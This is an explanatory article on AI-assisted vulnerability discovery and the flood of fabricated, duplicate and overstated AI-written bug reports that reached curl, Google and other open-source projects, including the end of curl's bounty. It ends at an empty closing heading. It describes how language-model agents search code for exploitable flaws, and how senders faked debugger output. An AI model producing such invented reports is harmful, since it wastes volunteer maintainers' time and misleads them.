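# AI-found vulnerabilities and duplicate bug reports in open-source software

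## How security flaws are found, reported and fixed, and where AI comes in

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Web browsers, phones and most servers depend on it. A project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, review reports and proposed changes and decide which changes to accept. Part of their work is dealing with vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break one of the software's security guarantees, for instance by reading data that should stay private.

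Finding vulnerabilities used to take an expert, a specialised tool or both. Since 2024, programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have also found them in real software. In *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude that by October 2025 such systems could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human intervention. People have also caused trouble for maintainers by using language models to send them reports that are false, present ordinary bugs as emergencies, or repeat earlier ones.

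### The life of a vulnerability report

The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes the usual process for handling a security flaw. It begins with a finder, who may be a user of the software, a hired security tester, an independent researcher or a contributor to the project. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, because attackers would also read a public post. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, gives projects a free form for receiving private reports, described in its *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*.

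A maintainer confirms within a day or two that the report has arrived, then triages it, deciding whether it is real, new, urgent and a security matter. If the report describes a vulnerability, the maintainer and the finder agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, normally publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists. Google's application security policy allows 90 days, which is about the longest default in use. Telling the maintainer first and the public later is called coordinated disclosure. According to OpenSSF, the deadline exists because many suppliers left their users exposed when they had none.

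The maintainers write and test the patch in private, since an attacker who saw it could work out the flaw before the release. They also request a CVE record, an entry with a unique number in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers free of charge. On the agreed day, the project publishes the new version with an advisory that describes the flaw and credits the finder.

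Users are still exposed until they install the new version, which can take longer than all the earlier steps combined. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that large organisations can need over half a year to get a client-software patch onto nine in ten of their machines.

One example is curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over networks. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, private reports go through the commercial platform HackerOne to a handful of trusted people. For a serious flaw, they prepare the fix in a private branch and merge it into the public code at most 48 hours before the release. curl is its own numbering authority, and the team eventually publishes every report, valid or not. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes on the blog daniel.haxx.se that handling a report can involve verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing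 the patch, working out when the bug first entered the code, writing the advisory, and corresponding with everyone concerned.

Some finders work for security firms or for companies that use the software. Others hope to earn money from a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenSSF says that finders should never request payment for unsolicited reports outside such a programme. Volunteer maintainers earn nothing for handling a report, whether it is true or false. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, mentions Geomys as an exception. It is an organisation of professional maintainers that companies fund through retainer contracts.

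### Four things a report can turn out to be

In an invented example, a library called PicRead opens image files. A finder sends the maintainer a file whose header gives the wrong length, and reports that PicRead reads past the end of its memory buffer and crashes. The maintainer can't tell from the crash alone what kind of report this is.

Suppose a photo-sharing site runs PicRead on pictures that strangers upload. Anyone could then supply the file that triggers the bad read, which might leak whatever lay next to the picture in memory. OpenSSF counts a flaw as a vulnerability if it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and this one plausibly compromises confidentiality.

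The same crash would be an ordinary bug, or "just a bug" as curl's maintainers put it, if PicRead opened only the icons that come with the program, from a folder that only the machine's administrator can write to. An attacker able to swap an icon would already control the machine and gain nothing from the crash. The defect would still be real and worth fixing. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* collects claims that depend on similar assumptions about what the attacker already has. In one, an attacker could run code on a server by forging a signed cookie, but only if the secret signing key had already leaked.

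A report is spurious if the vulnerability it claims cannot be triggered. For example, the finder might crash PicRead by calling one of its internal functions directly, with a length that the public function always rejects. No image file, however malformed, could cause that crash. A report is also spurious if it describes a function that PicRead does not contain. Maintainers call spurious reports "slop" when an AI wrote them.

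A report may also be a duplicate, meaning that the flaw is real but someone else has already reported it or the maintainer has already fixed it. Even a careful finder can submit a duplicate, because nobody outside the project can look up a report that is still under embargo.

Projects differ on which bugs count as vulnerabilities, so a finder can describe a bug accurately and still be wrong to report it as one. OpenSSF counts a loss of availability as a security harm, so a crash caused by an untrusted file would often qualify. It mostly would not at curl, whose maintainers reason that a malicious server able only to crash curl could do comparable harm by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data. They also expect applications to cope with a crash. They generally exclude flaws that appear only when an application uses the library against its documentation, as well as flaws in test code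 and unreleased code.

Human finders also often misjudged whether a bug was a vulnerability. In daniel.haxx.se's *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, written when curl was 24 years old, Stenberg said that telling the two apart was one of the hardest parts of the job. Over the preceding two years, the project had accepted 17 of 129 reports as vulnerabilities, about 13%. That was before AI-written reports became a problem, so it is a useful baseline for the later figures. In 2026 Stenberg judged that AI tools were still bad at making this distinction, and that human reporters were bad at it too.

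### Fuzzing and static analysis

Automated bug-finding and its false alarms both long predate language models. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails. *Raise or Check?* (2026) recounts that in the early 1990s Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings and crashed more than 24% of them. Modern fuzzers alter an input slightly, record which parts of the code it runs, and build further on the alterations that reach new parts. Tools such as AddressSanitizer, used alongside fuzzers, halt a program when they detect it accessing memory it should not, which exposes errors that could otherwise go unnoticed.

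Google's OSS-Fuzz service, launched in 2016, does this continuously and for free for open-source projects, 1,320 of them in August 2025. By default it rebuilds each project once a day, looks for new failures and checks whether old ones still occur.

A library does not run by itself, so somebody has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into calls to the library. If the harness makes those calls in the wrong order, or frees the same memory twice, it causes a crash that looks just like a fault in the library. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz, their own company's service, near zero. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, cite rates as high as 94%.

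Most of the gap probably comes from whether the harnesses were written by hand or generated automatically. OSS-Fuzz has relied largely on handwritten ones, while the high figures come from tools that generate them. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 94% and just under 100% for three such tools, and 20% for its own system, which adds an automated analysis of each crash. In tests of *MASFuzzer* (2026), another generator, 27 of 43 distinct crashes came from misuse of the library. *MASFuzzer* notes that it is often unclear whether a crash is due to misuse or a bug in the library, because C libraries lack built-in checks on what callers pass in. Handwritten harnesses also contain errors. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 of them in OSS-Fuzz and found 53 violations of their correctness rules, 45 of which maintainers confirmed.

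When Sheng's team wrote to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to offer AI-generated harnesses and bug reports, 58% never answered and 10% refused. Those who raised concerns mainly cited earlier automated tools that had swamped them with false positives.

Fuzzing also misses bugs in code it does not run. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, a media framework that had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when one researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The project's fuzzing harnesses ran only about 19% of its code.

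Static analysis avoids that limit by checking code without running it. The analyser traces the routes that data might take through the source and flags any that could end in an error. To miss as few errors as possible, it also traces routes that the program can never take. With PicRead, it might warn about the length field even though an earlier check makes the bad value impossible.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, examined 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that 328 were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so the false ones would have taken between 55 and 109 hours. The paper also cites earlier studies of large projects such as the Linux kernel, in which over 95% of alarms about one common error, the use of an empty memory address, were false. Tencent's developers got their alarms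 from a tool their own company had chosen to run, but an open-source maintainer may receive similar false alarms from strangers.

### How an AI agent searches code

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can open a file or run a command and the result returns to the model as new input. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published an early design called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser and other tools based on a human researcher's workflow, and verified the model's results automatically.

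*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a more recent setup at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and tell the agent to look for a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program copies the picture without first checking PicRead's length field. It then tests the hypothesis by running the program, with a debugger if necessary. If the expected failure does not occur, it drops or revises the hypothesis and tries again. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a reproducer, which is an input or script that triggers the failure again.

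Many copies of the agent work in parallel. A first pass rates each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Each copy then focuses on a different file, so hundreds of copies are less likely to report the same flaw. A final agent reviews the reports and removes those that are correct but trivial. In one search of the operating system OpenBSD, a thousand runs together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

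The test run is the step that matters most to the maintainer who receives the report. A language model can write a fluent account of a flaw from the source code alone. If its operator reports the flaw without testing it, the maintainer may receive an equally fluent account that overlooks a check in another file or describes a function that does not exist.

Running the program removes much of this risk, at least for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations. But it shows only that an error occurred in the program as the agent ran it. A test that calls PicRead's internal function directly will set off a genuine alarm, much as a bad fuzz harness does, but the alarm doesn't show who controls the input. Logic flaws, such as a missing permission check, are harder still to confirm, because they often cause no crash and somebody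 has to judge whether the behaviour violates a security guarantee.

A reproducer is good evidence but still needs checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports in 101 projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of other reproducers.

The same study separates AI-discovered reports, in which an AI tool found the problem, from AI-assisted reports, in which a person found it and then used AI to diagnose it, reproduce it or write it up. The difference matters for triage because someone who asks a chatbot to describe a crash has usually seen the software fail, but may be wrong about the cause.

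### Cheap to write, expensive to check

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the costs that people tend to lump together as "finding bugs". Let $C_G$ be the cost of generating candidate reports and $C_V$ the cost of validating, reproducing and deduplicating them. With $N_C$ candidates, of which a share $\pi_s$ survives validation, each validated finding costs

$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_C \cdot \pi_s}$$

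before the maintainer has done anything. Some invented numbers show where the weight lies. Say that 100 candidates cost $1 each to generate and $50 each to check, and that 5 are real. Each real finding then costs $1,020. If generation became free, the figure would fall only to $1,000. But a sender who skips the checking spends just $100 and leaves $5,000 of work to the maintainers, who also have to pay for the patch, the review and the advisory. Sheng and colleagues, writing about bad harnesses, call the effect "shifted triage burden".

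Checking reports still takes a lot of time, partly because rejecting one can mean showing that something cannot happen. To dismiss the PicRead report, the maintainer has to trace every route by which a file could reach the internal function. A plausible claim may take an afternoon to refute, compared with a minute for an absurd one. Long reports add to the work. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and curl now asks reporters to explain problems briefly and in their own words.

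Language models have also made a thorough report a less reliable sign of a careful reporter. Liu and colleagues found that reports involving AI tended to be more complete than others, with more of the details an investigator needs, but were not necessarily more valid.

*Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), from the colour-management library Little CMS, describes a series of "high importance" reports that the library's maintainer received within days. All were about the same imaginary flaw, and none included steps to reproduce it. Most of the senders did not answer when the maintainer wrote back. Such reports are both spurious and repetitive, but someone still has to open each one.

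Accurate reports create a different problem when several people find the same flaw at once. Lbath and colleagues point out that the 90-day period in coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it is fixed. They cite one estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws a year, which would put the risk over 90 days at roughly 1.4%. At that rate, secrecy does little harm and gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw. But if several people use similar models to search the same code in the same month, others may already know about the flaw when the embargo begins, and the maintainer has several finders to answer.

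Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports but owed vulnerability reports a prompt answer, because the finder supplied insight and confidentiality they could not easily get elsewhere. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models and get much the same findings. On this view, the bottleneck is working out which findings are real, and a stranger whom the maintainers don't already trust can do little to help with that.

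The argument depends on everyone having comparable models. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that this was only "sort of" true in June 2026, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months. The argument is also weaker for flaws that take unusual skill or an expensive search to find, where an embargo may still give real protection. Under curl's current policy, reporters take low- and medium-severity problems to the public issue tracker, ideally with a proposed fix, and the security team keeps only high and critical ones private until a release is ready.

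## Invented reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl opened its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. It paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that software companies fund.

By the start of 2024, the curl team had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities. Another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were neither, but Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that they had rarely wasted much of the team's time. Their senders had typically searched the source code for a suspicious pattern or run a basic scanner, hoping to earn a few dollars. Maintainers could recognise such reports quickly.

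### Two reports from late 2023

That essay, from January 2024, was also Stenberg's first complaint about reports written with language models. It describes two of them.

In autumn 2023 curl announced that it would soon publish a serious vulnerability. The day before publication, a user reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet, which would have given attackers a head start. The changes belonged to older flaws that curl had already published itself, and the report mixed up details from several of them. The user mentioned finding the issue with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so the team closed the report without much work.

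The other report arrived on the morning of 28 December 2023. It claimed that curl's code for the WebSocket protocol had a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked exactly where it happened, got more invented detail, asked again, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the replies too, but he couldn't be sure.

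Stenberg concluded that the better a worthless report looks, the more time and effort it takes to dismiss. He also didn't want to reject reports just because a model had helped with the wording, since some honest reporters use one to write in English. That left the team with no quick way to tell worthless reports from honest ones.

### Anatomy of an invented report

In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examines one example. The report attributed the problem to a function that does not exist in curl. It included a made-up session from gdb, a debugger that runs a program and shows its state when it stops. The crash shown in that session does not happen. The report also listed made-up values for the processor's registers, the small storage slots a processor works with, at the moment of the supposed crash.

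Each of these items would have saved the maintainer work in an honest report, but here each one had to be disproved. A function name shows the maintainer where to look, a debugger session is evidence that the reporter saw the program fail, and the registers can help the maintainer judge how much control an attacker would gain.

The slides do not identify the report, but it closely resembles one that curl received in May 2025. The sender of that report claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included setup instructions, a proof of concept and output from the gdb debugger. According to Brockmeier, the function it named did not exist either, and the gdb output was fake. Stenberg said he was a little inexperienced with such reports then and spent far too much time on it. Searching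 the source code for the function's name takes seconds, but a maintainer who has never seen faked debugger output has little reason to start there.

Most invented reports were less elaborate. By July 2025 Stenberg had published a list of 21 examples, six of which claimed a buffer overflow in their titles. One concerned a test server used by curl's developers, where even a real overflow would not meet the project's definition of a vulnerability. Two others blamed `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Using it is safe if the program has already checked the length, but a model trained on many warnings about `strcpy` may report it anyway. curl has since replaced it with its own function, which requires the length of the text and the size of its destination. Stenberg's main reason was to keep the length check next to the copying. In the blog post *My first 20,000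 curl commits* (2026), he mentions that the change also removes something chatbots were likely to report by mistake, though he expects them to find something else to report.

### Why the form, the bans and the ridicule failed

The decline began slowly in the second half of 2024. It also affected projects other than curl. In December 2024, Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several open-source projects, described a rise in reports that looked legitimate and took time to refute, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

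The problem got much worse in 2025. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The rest included a growing amount of what he called "human slop", which was equally bad but didn't obviously come from a model.

Three or four of the security team's seven members spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours on reports for every vulnerability it confirms. The upper figure is surely too high as an average, but some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

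curl had tried to push back in May 2025, after a report about a nonexistent function that heise's *cURL maintainer* describes as the last straw. The submission form on HackerOne now asked whether the reporter had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood it. Stenberg also announced instant bans for slop, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison. He added that curl had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

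The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. Those who admitted it got extra questions that they could have avoided by lying, so the form mainly burdened honest reporters.

Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but that only deters people who have built up a score. Even a ban that worked would have removed only one of many senders, most of whom curl had never dealt with before.

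Public ridicule worked somewhat better. In a keynote at the open-source conference FOSDEM in early 2026, reported by Brockmeier, Stenberg said it had worked to some degree but had not ended the reports. Ridicule can only deter people who hear about it before they send a report, and many senders had probably never read about curl's troubles. It could also hurt people who meant well. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 16 January 2026, Stenberg described a long discussion with someone who said the mockery had ruined their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration, since he knew the person only by an alias, but the conversation reminded him that such people are often misled and that this one might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still believed ridicule was among the better ways to get the message across.

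### The useful reports of autumn 2025

On 11 August 2025, three months after Stenberg said that no valid AI-assisted report had reached curl, Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw that curl confirmed and later published. The team uses an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg calls this the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to find a security problem accurately.

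In September the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old login method for file transfers. The report was accurate, but the code was so broken in other ways that no attacker could reach the flaw, and curl removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than two hundred suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. A second list had 47 items and a third had 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI analyser, sent about twenty more suspected problems and a separate report that curl confirmed as a vulnerability.

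These findings surprised the team because they already ran several conventional analysers and fuzzers on curl and fixed everything those tools flagged. Stenberg thinks one main reason the AI tools found more is that they read the source without building it. A conventional analyser needs a working build, and curl can be built in so many combinations that nobody can analyse them all, so the AI tools reached code that hardly any other tool had checked. They also compared the code with its comments and with the protocols it implements. They found a function whose comment called an argument optional, although leaving it out would crash the program. They also found that curl's code for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, did not mark a special byte the way the protocol requires. Another finding was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade.

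The curl team merged about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list. By mid-October, it had worked through 809 suspected problems from ZeroPath and Aisle and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to the *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. Most were small mistakes, and few were vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the tools an evolutionary step, noting that curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

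About 85% of the items led to no fix, but the maintainers were still pleased. Some of those items were false alarms, but many were real problems too minor to fix, and Stenberg found that even the ones he dismissed often contained some insight. Rogers and Fort also presented their lists as suspected problems and stayed in contact with the team. The same success rate would have been much harder for the maintainers to bear if they had received 809 separate vulnerability reports, each marked critical and in need of an urgent answer.

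### Closing the bounty

In the *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025, Stenberg counted nine new HackerOne submissions for the week, one of them a real vulnerability. Reporters now almost always used AI, and one report ran to 736 lines. In the second week of January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs and took a while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. By then, curl had received twenty submissions that year.

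Stenberg had by then proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation, and the programme ended on 31 January 2026. In his closing announcement on daniel.haxx.se, he counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and over $100,000 in rewards, or a little over $1,100 per vulnerability. That is cheap for expert work, and he considered the programme a success for most of the time it ran. But the share of reports that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

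In the announcement, Stenberg blamed AI for only part of this. He also suggested that researchers might have found most of the easy flaws in the first five years, which would lower the rate even without chatbots. And he had come to feel that many reporters, including those who wrote their own reports, were more interested in making a finding sound terrible than in helping to fix it.

Rogers, whose AI-generated lists had been so useful, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

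### Did the money cause the flood?

In its new security document, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, the curl team wrote that the bounty had created "too strong incentives" and led some people to invent flaws. The reasoning is easy to write down. Let $R$ be the reward, $p$ the chance that the project pays it, and $c$ what the report costs the sender to produce. Someone who only wants money sends the report if

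$$pR > c$$

If a report takes two days of skilled work worth $800, it isn't worth writing for curl's minimum reward of $500, even if payment is certain. If a chatbot produces one for $1, it is worth sending whenever the chance of payment exceeds 0.2%. For a critical flaw, with a reward of $10,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.01%, which fits Stenberg's remark that every report came labelled critical.

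The formula leaves out the time maintainers spend reviewing the report. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

Some people proposed charging reporters a fee, refundable if the report is valid. In the example above, a $10 fee would raise the break-even chance from 0.2% to about 2.2%. The curl project took the simpler step of removing the reward instead. Stenberg rejected the fee because international payments and refunds would create work of their own, and because some people with genuine findings could not or would not pay it.

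Some evidence supported the argument before curl acted on it. The project doesn't pay people for filing public issues or proposing code changes, and neither channel had seen a comparable wave of slop. However, proposed changes have to pass some 200 automated checks before a maintainer needs to look at them, which may by itself deter bad ones.

HackerOne's data, which Stenberg included in his announcement, showed that curl's report volume had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while volume at other open-source programmes that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. If bounty money were the main cause of curl's rise, those programmes should have seen a rise too. Stenberg still suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, but said it was unclear why curl had suffered more than others.

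On 4 February, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. In the *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, he wrote that reports had gone down, though slop had already turned up in the new inbox. By 25 February, the flood had "dried out substantially", according to his post *curl security moves again* (2026).

curl had stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg acknowledged that some senders might not have found the new address yet. GitHub's system also lacked features that curl needed. For example, it sent complete reports by ordinary email, which could leak them, and it offered no way to publish the invalid ones. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

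That was a better test, because curl was on the old platform but paid no money, and the volume of reports came back. In the *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, Stenberg put the year's rate at a little over double that of 2025. By May, in a post titled *The pressure*, he was reporting more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. After Stenberg's FOSDEM keynote, an audience member said that security reports had also increased at their project, by 600%, although it had never had a bounty.

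The quality of the reports did improve. In another post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared from curl's inbox since the spring, and the confirmed rate recovered. He does not credit the end of the bounty. When a reader asked what curl had done differently, he answered, under his handle bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

So money did not keep the volume of reports up, but Google's experience suggests it may still have attracted a worse mix. Google kept paying for flaws in its open-source software through most of 2026, when reporters had access to the same improved tools, and said in October that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. The comparison is loose because Google's complaints covered real coding errors with no security impact, which curl would file as "just a bug" rather than slop.

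### Google, the Internet Bug Bounty and others

Google launched its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program in August 2022. It covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and its rewards range from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

In March 2026 Google reported a "massive surge" of AI-generated submissions. Some contained hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others identified real errors in code that no attacker could reach (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Google stopped paying for some lower-tier flaws and demanded better proof for others. The proof could be a reproduction of the failure in Google's OSS-Fuzz fuzzing service or a fix that the project had already merged (CSO Online,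 *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026).

That wasn't enough, and from 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the software itself) through this programme. It still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as a way to tamper with how Google builds and distributes the software, and all reports sent before that date remain open. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that some flaws affecting Google Cloud may still qualify under a separate programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen the programme to product vulnerabilities.

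The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions at the end of March 2026. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. HackerOne's stated reason for the pause differs from the reasons curl and Google gave. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne said AI was expanding discovery and upsetting the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The fund was therefore spending most of its money on finding flaws, which had become easier. If curl had kept its bounty, it would have had to look for a new funder within two months.

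Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript outside a browser, has also paused its bounty because it lost funding (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). Heise's *Due to AI* reports that the file-sharing project Nextcloud suspended payments because of invalid AI-generated reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty was still closed at the time. Nextcloud still credits people who report real flaws, but only accepts reports that the sender has checked by hand and can support with screenshots.

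Several programmes now ask for some kind of proof. Anyone can forge a screenshot or a debugger transcript, such as the invented gdb session. A reproducer is better evidence because the maintainer can run it. Google's OSS-Fuzz requirement is stricter still because the failure has to occur in a system that the sender doesn't control.

GitHub asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (May 2026). Asking for a concrete impact addresses a separate problem from forgery, which is that many of the reports GitHub had been receiving showed no real security impact.

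Node.js has introduced a minimum for HackerOne's Signal, a score based on how a reporter's earlier submissions turned out. Opening a new account can get around a ban but not this requirement, because a new account has no record. The requirement also makes it harder for newcomers to report a genuine first finding.

HackerOne's customers together received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. That share is several times curl's in 2025, so curl received an unusually high proportion of invalid reports that year, although companies and open-source projects may count valid reports differently.

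A capable AI tool does not guarantee a high acceptance rate either. XBOW, a commercial agent that tests systems by trying to break into them, has reached 84.62% on its maker's own benchmarks, as Happe, Cito and Wachter note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Benchmark tasks have known solutions, but a bounty programme also has to decide whether a finding is new and whether it matters, which the benchmark score does little to measure.

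### What a bounty still buys

curl still receives real vulnerability reports without paying for them. All the vulnerabilities it has confirmed in the last few years were of low or medium severity, and for flaws like those a reward no longer seems to buy much. AI tools find them, and enough people are willing to send them in for credit or out of goodwill.

Rewards may still be worthwhile for harder flaws. Google raised its top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million while it was restricting its open-source programme. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, with the emphasis on complex vulnerabilities that still need human expertise. A volunteer project cannot match such sums. Even if it pays researchers, it can lose those it most wants to keep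 when their reports wait in the same queue as everyone else's. Shubham Shah, a security researcher who has reported flaws to some programmes for a decade, told Help Net Security that reviews of legitimate reports now take far longer. Shah doesn't expect to keep sending original research to programmes that can't distinguish established researchers from those with no credibility.

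## curl after the bounty: accurate reports in large numbers

Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by 22 April 2026, about seven weeks after curl returned to HackerOne, the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15 to 16%. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when volume had already more than doubled.

If the number of reports doubles while the share confirmed as vulnerabilities rises from 5% to 15%, the team has six times as many vulnerabilities to deal with each month. In his October slides, Stenberg says each report takes hours to days of work. He notes that better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick.

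### A report every twenty hours

In mid-April the team received a report every 20 hours on average, Stenberg (2026) wrote in the *Daniel's week* of 18 April. That Friday he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was just a bug. A week earlier, he had counted seven new reports, one of them a vulnerability. He added that several recent reports had really been about unclear documentation, and that very few reporters helped with a fix.

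Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Reporters seldom named their tools, but Stenberg could tell from the wording. He also saw duplicates that matched in so much detail that he thought people could not have produced them without AI. In June he warned reporters in the guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that an overloaded team might already have seen the same finding seven times.

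When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same thing, people from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Projects without the problem had little reason to answer, so the replies can't be used to estimate how common it was. Submissions also arrived unevenly. Two days after the post, in the *Daniel's week* of 24 April, Stenberg (2026) reported several days without any, and wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes that higher AI prices were responsible.

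### The tools curl runs itself

curl's maintainers use the same kinds of tool as the people who send them reports. By May, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, scans with Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVE records. The project also has GitHub Copilot and Augment Code comment on proposed changes. Stenberg says these review bots regularly catch mistakes, and that curl uses them in addition to human reviewers.

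Reviewing changes this way can save a lot of work later, because curl doesn't count flaws in unreleased code as vulnerabilities. A mistake that a bot catches before a release needs no advisory or CVE record. But the bots mostly review new code, while many of the flaws that outsiders report are years old. Stenberg (2026) noted in the *Daniel's week* of 12 June that outsiders also run a wider range of models on curl than the project does.

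One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because it was good at finding security flaws. The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access, but weeks passed and he never received it. Someone who already had access instead scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fifth was just a bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives. In July Stenberg published the full report, which contains 35 findings. The team had dealt with all of them by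 then, Stenberg (2026) wrote in the *Daniel's week* of 3 July.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. He acknowledged that such an advantage would be hard to show on curl, because those tools had already removed the easier bugs, and that the model might do much better on other code.

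The scan also reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's *Release presentation* for curl 8.21.0, released on 24 June, lists two use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The previous release came out on 29 April, a week before the scan, so both flaws were almost certainly in the code that the model scanned. A single clean scan, even by a strong model, is therefore weak evidence that code is free of a given kind of flaw.

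### The strain on the maintainers

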